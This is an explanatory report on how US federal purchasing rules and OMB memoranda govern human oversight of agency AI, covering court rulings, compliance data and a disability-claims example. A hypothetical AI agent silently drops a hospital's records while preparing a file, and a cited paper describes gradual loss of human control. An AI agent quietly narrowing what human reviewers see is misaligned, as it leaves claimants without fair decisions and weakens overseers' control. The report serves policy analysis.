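# Government purchasing rules and human control over AI decisions

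## What are purchasing rules, and how can a government set them without a new law?

A purchasing rule is a condition that a government sets on what its agencies buy, or on how they use what they have bought. US presidents have long used such conditions to stop contractors from discriminating in hiring, to hold down prices and to raise wages. Since 2024, federal agencies have also had binding purchasing rules for artificial intelligence, some of which deal with how much of a decision an agency may leave to a machine.

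Delegation to AI means that an AI system makes a decision, or takes an action, that a person would otherwise make or take. For example, an official known as a rater used to judge how disabled a veteran claiming compensation was. Then the Department of Veterans Affairs installed an automated claims system, and software took over the rating. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) mentions this case among many others. The federal definition of AI covers even simple statistical models, if they learn from data.

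Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, stop or reverse what an AI system does. A rater might see which medical findings produced the veteran's score and have the power to overrule it. Or the software might issue the rating on its own, and a person would read the file only if the veteran appealed. Both count as oversight, but they give people very different amounts of control.

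Much of this is settled when an agency buys a tool. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes Senator Gary Peters, who told a 2023 hearing that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. A vendor that designs a scoring system has to choose what the system predicts, which data it learns from, and whether wrongly refusing a claim is worse than wrongly granting one. Mulligan and Bamberger, two Berkeley scholars, argue that these are policy choices, and that an agency adopts them when it signs the contract, usually without knowing what they are. In their leading example, Wisconsin judges consulted a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. A defendant challenged this up to the state's supreme court, but the courts never established how the software used gender. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records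 requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states and found only one jurisdiction that could supply the algorithm and details of its development.

The idea of procurement as policy comes from Mulligan and Bamberger, who meant it as a criticism. They wanted agencies to stop treating AI systems as office equipment and to subject the choices built into them to the public reasoning that administrative law requires for other policies. Catherine Crump had made a related point about police surveillance in 2016.

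*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that in the longer run people could lose their influence over the main systems of society through incremental AI development, even without a single transformative advance or an openly hostile machine. Government is an obvious place where this could happen. An agency might hand over one kind of decision after another because the software is faster or cheaper. Each step looks sensible, and nobody ever decides that officials should stop running the program. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would take comprehensive regulation and international coordination, so purchasing rules, which governments already have, could be only a small part of their remedy.

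### Who makes the rules, and whom each one binds

The 2021 vaccination rule for federal contractors shows how a president can impose a duty on contractors without a vote in Congress. The appeals court in *Georgia v. President of the United States* described the steps. On September 9, President Biden signed an executive order telling agencies to put a clause in their contracts that required compliance with a task force's safety guidance. On September 24, the task force published guidance requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. The acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the president's policies for running the government, then determined that the requirement would make contracting more economical and efficient. That determination made the guidance binding, and agencies could then write the clause into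 new contracts, renewals and extensions.

An order to an agency therefore does nothing to a private firm until a contract carries it across. The main US instruments differ in how far they reach:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies |
| OMB memorandum | OMB | Federal agencies, but no private firms |
| Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) | The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (part of OMB), the Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA | Agencies when they buy, and contractors through its standard clauses |
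| Class deviation | An agency that has approval to depart from the FAR | Contractors in a whole class of contracts |
| GSA clause | GSA, which runs contracts that the whole federal government can buy from | Vendors that sell through those contracts |
| Single contract | One agency and one vendor | The two parties, plus subcontractors if the contract has a flow-down (a duty to pass the condition on) |

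The instruments also differ in speed. The FAR is the government's general rulebook for buying, and formally changing it requires proposing a rule and taking comments. The current administration is rewriting all of it. Edwards (2026), in *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative*, reported a first batch of proposed rules in June, covering 19 parts of the regulation. Four more followed in September, with 31 days for comment, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). As of late October, no acquisition rule covered how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

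A class deviation can take effect before any formal rulemaking. On March 26, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14398, which restricts contractors' diversity programs. By April, a deviation from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) was putting the order into effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026). The condition can apply across federal contracting.

Agencies can move this fast partly because Congress exempted matters of agency management and public contracts from the usual rulemaking process. For most new rules, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish a draft and take comments.

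### How much of this happens without Congress

In the US, Congress told OMB to write its AI memoranda, so it is not quite right to say that the government set AI policy through purchasing "without legislation." *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the instruction to two laws. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to produce guidance for agencies, with public input, to reduce bias and "any unintended consequences" of government AI. Two years later OMB had produced nothing, so Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. That act also pointed OMB to principles from a 2020 Trump executive order and required agencies to keep a public inventory of their AI uses.

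The two statutes mostly left open what the guidance should require. An executive order that Biden signed in October 2023 called for "minimum practices", the safeguards an agency must have in place before it uses AI with serious effects on people. OMB wrote the practices, releasing a draft for public comment two days after the order and the final memorandum in March 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and told OMB to revise the memorandum, and OMB issued a replacement on April 3, 2025. Although the statutes had not changed, the new memorandum no longer required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or to keep a way to opt out.

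Friedler and Selbst point out that the Trump administration could not drop civil rights from the memorandum altogether, because Congress had written that concern into the 2020 act. Within such limits, a president has fairly wide freedom to change the content of these rules without a new law, and could make them much weaker. But a president who issued no AI memorandum at all would be ignoring two acts of Congress.

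Friedler and Selbst argue that a large organization needs an "intermediate instrument", such as a memorandum, between general principles and individual contracts. Agencies reported more than two thousand AI uses in 2024, including detecting invasive bullfrogs at the Interior Department and estimating which patients were at risk of suicide at Veterans Affairs. A principle such as "AI should be accountable" gives the official in charge of either system no practical guidance, and writing a separate rule for every use would be impractical. The memoranda require every agency to appoint a chief AI officer, list its AI uses, test the serious ones before deployment and shut down any that fall short, but they leave specialists in each field to work out what a good test is.

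Friedler and Selbst acknowledge a drawback to this approach. OMB lacks experts in most of the fields where agencies use AI, so it needs requirements it can check from outside, and those are mainly procedures. OMB can find out whether an agency tested its claims software and trained its raters, but not easily whether the raters catch the software's mistakes. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum while she worked at the White House, so readers may want to discount her view of its importance a little. The argument about structure doesn't depend on her view, though, because an administration hostile to much of the Biden text kept its basic structure.

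### The legal limit on governing by contract

Few people doubt that OMB can tell agencies how to use their own software. The legal authority is less clear when a purchasing condition governs how a vendor runs its business. For such conditions, presidents usually rely on the Procurement Act of 1949, which Congress passed to create an "economical and efficient system" of federal purchasing. The act lets the president prescribe policies that the president "considers necessary to carry out" the act, as long as they are consistent with it. Courts have disagreed for decades about how much this allows.

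The generous reading comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). In 1978 President Carter announced voluntary wage and price standards for the entire economy. To give them force, the administration required firms with federal contracts above $5 million to certify that they were complying. It expected the requirement to cover 65 to 70 percent of procurement spending, about $50 billion. Labor unions sued. The court upheld the program because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the standards and the goals of economy and efficiency. It reasoned that firms that held their prices down would charge the government less in negotiated contracts, and that lower inflation would cut the government's future costs. The judges added that nobody has a right to a federal contract, so a firm that disliked the terms could go without one. They also warned that they were not writing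 the president "a blank check".

The outcome of *Kahn* matters here as well as its test. Carter was openly using federal purchasing to change behavior throughout the private economy, and the court allowed it.

The warning about blank checks was a weak restraint. By 2003 the same court had accepted that an order could stand despite an obvious argument that it would raise procurement costs. *A Missed Opportunity*, a student note in the *Cardozo Law Review*, finds no inherent limit in the *Kahn* test.

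In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a case about Biden's vaccination rule for contractors' employees, the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, rejected the nexus test. It read "economical and efficient" as a statement of the act's purpose that gives the president no power by itself. Under that reading, the president can only direct agencies to use powers that Congress gave them in the act's specific provisions. Agencies may set standards for the things they buy, but the judges found nothing that let every agency set health conditions for contractors' employees in every contract. They held that Biden had "likely" exceeded his authority, which was all they had to decide for a preliminary injunction. *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, from the law firm Wiley, counts three appeals courts in all that held the rule exceeded the president's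 authority. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because it viewed the government as acting as a customer rather than a regulator. Biden withdrew the rule in 2023, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its opinion as moot, so that opinion is no longer precedent.

The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (2024) argues that most appeals courts still read the act broadly, and that the vaccination rulings were partly a reaction to an unusually sweeping rule. Rulings on Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors only partly support that view. The Tenth Circuit upheld the wage order as applied to seasonal recreation workers, as The Regulatory Review's *A Win for the Federal Government's Contracting Power* describes, and the Fifth Circuit lifted an injunction against it. But in *Nebraska v. Su* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the wage order also went beyond the act,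 even though pay is a much more ordinary contract term than a medical treatment.

Lawsuits over Trump's diversity order are now testing the limits of the Procurement Act. Plaintiffs in Maryland argue that the order exceeds the president's authority under the Act and violates free speech, according to Proskauer's *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities Challenged in Federal Lawsuit*. Nineteen state attorneys general and the District of Columbia sued separately in June 2026. On October 14, a federal judge in Maryland declined to block the order because its challengers had not shown that it likely violates free speech, as Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reported. That finding doesn't settle whether the order exceeds the Procurement Act.

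Whether an AI clause would survive a legal challenge depends largely on what it requires. Even the Eleventh Circuit accepted that agencies may set "specific, output-related standards" to get the features they want. A requirement that claims software show its reasons and let a rater overrule it describes the product, so it would probably survive under either reading. A condition on how the vendor builds or sells AI for all its other customers looks more like the vaccination rule, because it governs the firm rather than the thing the agency is buying. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to steer the private market through contracts, because the clauses that would affect that market most directly are also the easiest to challenge in court. A safer clause has to affect it indirectly, through the vendor's own business decisions.

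### From a federal contract to a private market

Some writers do hope for this. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* describes procurement as a potential "critical regulatory lever" for AI that researchers and policymakers have overlooked. Spelled out, the hope is a chain with four links:

1. Someone in government writes a rule, for instance that a rater must be able to see the grounds for a disability score and overrule it.
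2. Agencies apply the rule, and don't waive it or tick a box.
3. Vendors change their products to comply.
4. Private buyers, such as an insurer that handles disability claims, receive the changed product or copy the condition into their own contracts.

The chain can break at any link. A vendor might build the override only into the government's version, or the insurer might get it and switch it off. The last link is also the hardest to establish because it requires spillover, which is a change that a government purchasing rule causes in what private buyers get or demand. An insurer may want an override for its own reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, so its software could come to look just like the government's even if the purchasing rule had no effect on it.

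## How much human control do the US memoranda on federal AI use require?

The main federal rule on human control over AI decisions is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. In April 2025 it replaced the Biden administration's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. Both memoranda require agencies to arrange human oversight for a class of serious uses, but neither requires a person to make every important decision. How much human oversight a system must have therefore depends largely on how the agency decides whether it belongs to that class.

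M-25-21 still appears to be in force. OMB's public list of memoranda, which runs to June 24, 2026, has no later title that amends or replaces it. A later OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds contract terms for buying language models and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. On August 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told departments in its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), that M-25-21 takes precedence wherever the two conflict.

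### Which systems the memoranda cover

An agency first has to decide whether its software is AI. Both memoranda use the broad definition that Congress wrote into a 2019 defense law, but OMB excluded software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". A program that applies a fixed table of impairments to a disability claim could therefore refuse the claim without human review, and neither memorandum would apply. Some commenters on the 2023 draft wanted OMB to name automated decision systems in the definition. OMB declined because such systems don't always rely on AI, as it explained in its reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

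Next, the agency determines whether the AI is "high-impact." M-25-21 applies that label when the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, credit, housing and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. M-24-10 used the same phrase but had two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. The merged category is wider in one respect, since the old rights category covered only decisions about a specific person or organization, but the new definition no longer mentions damage to the climate or the environment.

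OMB did not define "principal basis" in either memorandum. In M-25-21, it wrote that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". A footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact field without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. An agency that has a person review the software's output before the decision can cite that footnote and argue that the reviewer, rather than the software, supplied the principal basis.

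OMB also listed uses that agencies must presume to be serious. The lists in M-24-10 had 28 entries, and the list in M-25-21 has 15. M-25-21 no longer lists detecting emotions, catching students who cheat, protecting voting systems or advising on child custody, although any of these uses could still meet the general definition.

The change in what triggers the presumption probably matters more than the shorter list. M-24-10 applied the presumption to a listed use if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, so a score that merely swayed a rater was enough to put the burden on the agency. M-25-21 applies it to listed uses in which the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. The newer test is nearly circular, because an agency that has found the AI to be a principal basis has already done most of the analysis that the presumption would spare it.

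M-25-21 also makes it easier to take a listed use out of the category. Under M-24-10, only the agency's chief AI officer could do this, after a documented risk assessment, and the officer had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Now an "appropriate agency official" can do it by sending the chief AI officer a written explanation, which OMB may ask to see. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination.

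The memoranda exclude basic research and any AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category for systems used in military, intelligence and classified work, regardless of the AI's effects. In 2023, commenters warned that agencies could use the national security exclusion to shield AI in law enforcement and immigration. OMB replied that Biden's executive order required the exclusion and that federal law limits which systems qualify. M-25-21 keeps the exclusion and separately exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices even for their other systems. For national security systems, it refers agencies to other policies, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. Many of the uses in which a mistake could be deadliest therefore depend on separate rules. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster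 and work more closely with AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

### When a human reviewer takes a system out of the category

OPM's hiring guidance gives a detailed official interpretation of "principal basis". OPM consulted OMB on it, but presents it as OPM's own view and leaves each agency to make its own determination. OPM tells agencies to identify what actually justifies a decision in the documented workflow.

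Suppose AI summarizes a job applicant's documents, and an official then reads the documents themselves, reaches an independent conclusion and records the reasons. OPM would generally not treat that AI as high-impact, because the official's own review justifies the decision. If officials only approve what the software produces, the use is high-impact even if they sign the decision. When an official can't trace a score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers, OPM considers the score a likely principal basis for the decision, no matter who certifies it.

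This is a sensible way to find out whether a person is really deciding, but it exempts an agency that reports independent review from the minimum practices, including the training and monitoring that might show whether the review is independent. OPM tries to make up for this by calling for quality checks on samples of the AI's work and a record of the official's own conclusion. Its model paperwork also commits the agency to a new determination if audits show that the review isn't working. These conditions are useful, but an agency eager to use the tool judges for itself whether it has met them.

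Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the guidance was generally a positive step. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), Anex-Ries objected that some tools, such as AI that assesses job candidates and recommends some of them, can strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, had the opposite concern, that "overly cautious" agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

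### What agencies must do with high-impact AI

M-25-21 requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before deployment, an agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. While the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a way to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public.

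M-24-10 had nine practices for all serious uses and six more for rights-impacting AI. The count exaggerates the difference, because OMB folded some of the old practices into broader ones. The independent evaluation, for example, is now part of the impact assessment. The wording on human control changed in ways that a count doesn't capture:

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
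| Human oversight | Agencies had to identify decisions and actions that AI may not take without additional human oversight | Agencies must ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Fail-safe | Mandatory where a person could not practicably step in at once | Mandatory "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| Operator training | Had to prepare operators to interpret the output and combat problems such as automation bias | Must prepare operators to interpret the output and manage "associated risks" |
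| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable; if no appeal was possible, the agency had to create another form of human oversight | For all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Notice to people harmed | Mandatory for rights-impacting AI | No requirement |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Mandatory for rights-impacting AI where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in pilot programs, "when possible" |

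The change to the oversight requirement matters most for delegation. M-24-10 required an agency to set limits on what its software could do alone, although OMB let the agency choose those limits. M-25-21 has no such requirement. Nothing in its text clearly prevents an agency from treating a supervisor's monthly check of a sample of cases as suitable oversight.

Both memoranda explain fail-safes with the same example, a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and so can't wait for a person's approval. In M-24-10, the fail-safe was a substitute for a person who couldn't intervene quickly enough. M-25-21 applies the requirement to high-impact AI generally, whether or not a person could intervene in time, although an agency whose existing practices include no fail-safe could argue that it doesn't need one.

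Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. OMB defined the term in M-24-10 and told agencies to train operators to guard against it. The current memorandum, M-25-21, doesn't mention automation bias, though agencies can still cover it in their training.

M-25-21's appeals provision extends human review to safety uses, which the old practice did not cover, but removes the duty to create some other form of human oversight where an appeal is impossible. Without notice, a person also may not know that there was an AI decision to contest. Other law, such as constitutional due process, can still require notice of a decision, and OMB explained in 2024 that its practices supplemented such existing duties and did not replace them. But that law would not necessarily require an agency to disclose that it used AI.

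### What OMB kept and what it dropped

M-25-21 kept the strongest requirement, that an agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use of AI that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. It gave agencies a year to document that they had put the practices in place, a deadline that passed in April 2026. One commenter on the 2023 draft had doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI. OMB cited the two AI statutes and its older authority over federal information technology, but declined to commit in advance to consequences such as tying an agency's budget to compliance.

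OMB also kept chief AI officers, governance boards at the large agencies, yearly public inventories of AI uses, and public compliance plans every two years until 2036. It lowered the minimum rank for chief AI officers at smaller agencies by one grade. In a larger change, agencies must now let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI use. This puts the decision closer to people who know the program, but they may also be under the most pressure to clear a backlog.

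M-25-21 omits most of the language on equity that was in M-24-10. Under M-24-10, agencies had to check whether rights-impacting AI performed worse for some demographic groups and whether other data could stand in for race or age. They also had to consult affected communities. If an agency couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions. Under M-25-21, agencies must describe any data about legally protected groups, plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination, and monitor for possible violations of civil rights law.

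M-24-10 also directed agencies not to use serious AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. M-25-21 requires agencies to describe the AI's benefits and potential impacts and then have someone sign to accept the risk, but it doesn't require the benefits to outweigh the risks.

An agency has two ways to avoid the minimum practices even when a use is clearly high-impact. The first is a waiver, which both memoranda allow. The agency's chief AI officer must find in writing that following a practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must confirm the waiver every year. The officer can't delegate this decision. Departments may also write their own additional rules and loosen those as they like. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security updated its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any part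 of it, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). A waiver of OMB's minimum practices would presumably still have to meet OMB's conditions.

The other way is a pilot program, which is a new exemption. M-24-10 excused agencies only when they were evaluating a product to buy or running controlled tests, and it expressly ruled out most real-world use. M-25-21 exempts real-world pilots "of limited scale and duration" if the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies running these pilots must apply the minimum practices only "where practicable". OMB set no maximum number of people or months for them.

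Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found the 2025 guidance on agencies' use of AI similar to the earlier guidance. Friedler and Selbst trace the protections in both memoranda to earlier civil rights work by advocates, academics and government, and note that the second memorandum reflects the new administration's priorities. The White House presented the new guidance as a break, announcing in a fact sheet that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" (quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*). In the White House (2025) announcement, Lynne Parker, a White House science official, welcomed the removal of "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions".

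The administration had an obvious reason to exaggerate its break with Biden, and M-25-21 kept much the same structure for managing AI inside agencies. An official who ran a compliance program under Biden's M-24-10 would recognize nearly all of it. The new memorandum changes more for people whose claims an agency refuses, because they have lost the right to learn that AI was involved and the chance to ask for a human instead.

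### A disability claim under both memoranda

Suppose an agency buys a system that learned from thousands of past disability claims. It reads a claimant's medical file and produces a score that sets the monthly payment. Because the system learned from data, it counts as AI under both memoranda.

Under M-24-10, the agency had to presume that the system was rights-impacting, since the score would at least significantly influence a decision about benefits. Under M-25-21, deciding benefit claims is still on the list, but the answer depends on how the agency uses the score:

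- **The software issues the rating itself.** The score is plainly a principal basis, and the system is high-impact.
- **A rater sees the score and approves it.** On OPM's reasoning, which it wrote for hiring but based on the same definition, the system is still high-impact.
- **A rater reads the medical evidence, reaches a rating independently and records why.** The agency can probably conclude that the system isn't high-impact. The minimum practices then don't apply, and the rater's review is the main safeguard.

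If the system is high-impact, agency staff must test it and write an impact assessment before launch. If the vendor keeps its code secret, staff can run sample claims through the system and study the scores. A colleague who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign it. M-24-10 also required staff to consult people who claim disability benefits, compare the system's accuracy across groups, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.

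Neither memorandum requires a rater to decide each claim. M-24-10 required the agency to determine which ratings the software could not issue alone. A cautious agency might have chosen every refusal, while a less cautious one might have chosen only severe or unusual cases. Under M-25-21, the agency could let the software issue both grants and refusals while staff monitored the overall results, provided it could defend that as suitable oversight. The laws that govern the benefit program might still require an official to make the decision, and neither memorandum overrides them.

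Suppose the system refuses a claim. Under M-24-10, the agency had to tell the claimant that AI had led to the refusal and explain any right to appeal. Where practicable, a person then had to consider the appeal. The claimant might also have been able to ask for a human rater instead of the software from the start. Under M-25-21, a person must be available to review the refusal when appropriate, and the agency can use its ordinary appeals process. The refusal letter doesn't have to mention AI. A person may never look at the file of a claimant who doesn't appeal.

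The agency must also keep checking the system as medical practice and the mix of claims change. M-24-10 required a human review at least once a year, with new testing in real conditions. M-25-21 requires periodic human review "where feasible" and sets no minimum frequency. Software can do much of the routine monitoring under either memorandum. If the system falls short of the minimum practices, the agency must turn it off unless the chief AI officer has granted a waiver.

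### AI agents that act in small steps

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching records, choosing among them and sending messages, without waiting for a person at each step. Both memoranda define AI to include "an intelligent software agent", so they cover agents in principle, but it is less clear when an agent counts as high-impact.

The agency might use an AI agent to prepare disability files for human raters. The agent requests hospital records and gives up on one hospital after two unanswered messages. It discards a scan that looks like a duplicate, puts the remaining documents in order and writes a summary. None of these outputs decides the claim, but together they determine what the rater sees, and a missing hospital record could turn a grant into a refusal.

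M-24-10's wording handled this case better. The agent's work as a whole would "significantly influence" the outcome of a listed decision, which would at least have triggered the presumption, although the chief AI officer could still have rebutted it by arguing that no output was a principal basis. M-25-21 tells agencies to evaluate the AI's "specific output", so an agency could assess each of the agent's steps separately and find that none is high-impact.

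It could also treat the whole job as one use, and there is some support for doing so. OPM looks across the documented workflow for what justifies a decision. For applicant screening, it expects the official to review the entire package, including the source documents. But OPM did not discuss an agent that assembles the package. A rater could read every page, reach their own conclusion, and still depend on the agent's choice of pages.

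OMB knew that AI could affect people in such inconspicuous ways. In both memoranda, a passage on risk mentions AI that "performs a background task or silently declines to take an action". But that passage describes the risks that agencies should manage and does not change the test for which systems are high-impact.

An agent that acts directly on a person is a simpler case. If it suspends someone's payments, its output is the principal basis for the suspension because there is no other basis. The gap in the current wording therefore concerns agents that shape a decision someone else formally makes. For safety uses, M-24-10 was clearer about direct action because it covered AI whose output "produces an action", a phrase that M-25-21 drops.

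Official guidance has so far done little to close this gap. Judging by their titles, none of the OMB memoranda listed up to June 2026 is about agents, and OPM's hiring guidance does not deal with them separately. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* covers how agencies should keep records of their AI use. It lists five common federal uses, such as summarizing documents and drafting text, and in each of them a user gives the AI an instruction and gets back a piece of writing. It also allows agencies to destroy some intermediate records once a later record exists. That is reasonable for rough drafts, but an agent's intermediate records might be the only evidence of why a hospital's file never reached the rater.

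Some officials already expect AI agents to work without a person watching each step. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer has the resources for it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges, a strong risk management framework, continuous monitoring and a protected zone in the agency's network. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favor of keeping people in the loop.

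Rojas's conditions are mainly about security. They limit what an agent can reach on a network, whereas M-25-21 addresses the effects on the person involved. The agent in the disability example could lose a medical record even with very few privileges. For routine IT work, M-25-21 would rarely be an obstacle for Rojas. An agency that wanted to use agents on benefit claims without enough staff to oversee them would have to drop the plan, obtain a waiver, or conclude that the agents are not high-impact, which is the easiest option under the current wording.

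## Do US agencies follow the minimum practices?

Agencies have faced two deadlines for adopting the minimum practices. The first was December 1, 2024, and OMB excused about nine in ten of the serious uses then on record from meeting it. At the second, on April 3, 2026, a few agencies reported full compliance and others moved systems out of the high-impact category. At least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, published no update that month.

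Most public information about compliance comes from the use case inventories, which agencies compile themselves. An agency that completes an entry is claiming that it tested the system, but a blank entry may only mean that nobody filled in the form.

### December 2024: more time for almost everyone

M-24-10 required agencies to stop using rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI that lacked the minimum practices, unless they had an extension or a waiver. According to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's official *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), agencies had reported 227 such uses by December 16, and OMB had given 206 of them up to another year to comply. OMB considered why the agency was late, how it was managing the risks in the meantime, and whether turning the system off would interrupt a critical service. Agencies most often wanted more time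 for independent evaluations, reducing emerging risks and impact assessments. The council did not say how many waivers agencies had granted.

Many of the systems with extensions had met part of the requirements. The federal chief information officer reported in *AI in Action* (Martorana 2025) that by the same date agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the serious uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal or opt out. These percentages are a little hard to reconcile with the number of extensions. By these figures, at most about 45 uses lacked an impact assessment and 68 lacked an evaluation, so at least 90 or so of the extensions must have covered something else.

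The December count also seems to have missed the Justice Department. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives a later total of 2,133 uses, 351 of them serious. That is 124 more serious uses than in December, the same number that Justice reported. Martorana's list of the four largest users also omits Justice, although its 240 uses would have put it second. If Justice did file late, the extension figures don't cover its law enforcement systems.

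The extensions would have expired by December 2025, but M-25-21 moved the deadline to April 2026. An agency that had not finished its evaluation in December 2024 could therefore keep running the system without one for another 16 months.

### What the 2025 inventories record

The 2025 inventories came out late, in January 2026, because of a 43-day government shutdown. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes a rise in the combined total to about 3,600 uses, partly because of changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began listing research and development projects. High-impact uses made up 12 percent of the total, compared with roughly 16 percent for the two older categories in 2024.

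AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's file, counts 3,611 uses at 41 agencies. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, 114 at Justice, 55 at Homeland Security and 29 at Energy. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most uses, 447, but classed only two as high-impact. Veterans Affairs interpreted the category much more broadly and included a voice bot for its call centers, as Government Executive (2026) reported.

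For the 445 high-impact uses, AI Analytics sorted the agencies' answers about each safeguard:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 (10%) | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 (8%) | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 (8%) | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 (9%) | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 (10%) | 82 | 0 | 318 |
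| Fail-safe | 37 (8%) | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 (4%) | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 (11%) | 81 | 0 | 317 |

These numbers look worse than the 2024 ones, but they probably exaggerate the decline. The table includes systems that agencies had not yet launched, which don't need the safeguards until they go live. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information, counting "in progress" as lacking. Agencies first published these inventories about two months before the April deadline, so the Brookings figure mostly shows how much they still had to do or write down.

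### April 2026: compliance, reclassification and silence

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the second deadline, compared their answers with their updated inventories, and found that the results varied widely (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, said it had complied. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The Labor Department also reported full compliance, but it had only one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information from documents. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact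 uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed use did not yet meet all the requirements.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services neither answered nor posted an update. Justice and Homeland Security together had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, many of them in law enforcement. Homeland Security had been partially shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

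Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields. If any systems lacked the safeguards between April and July, the department should have turned them off. The inventory doesn't show whether the department put the safeguards in place late or only reported them late.

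### How a system escapes the requirements

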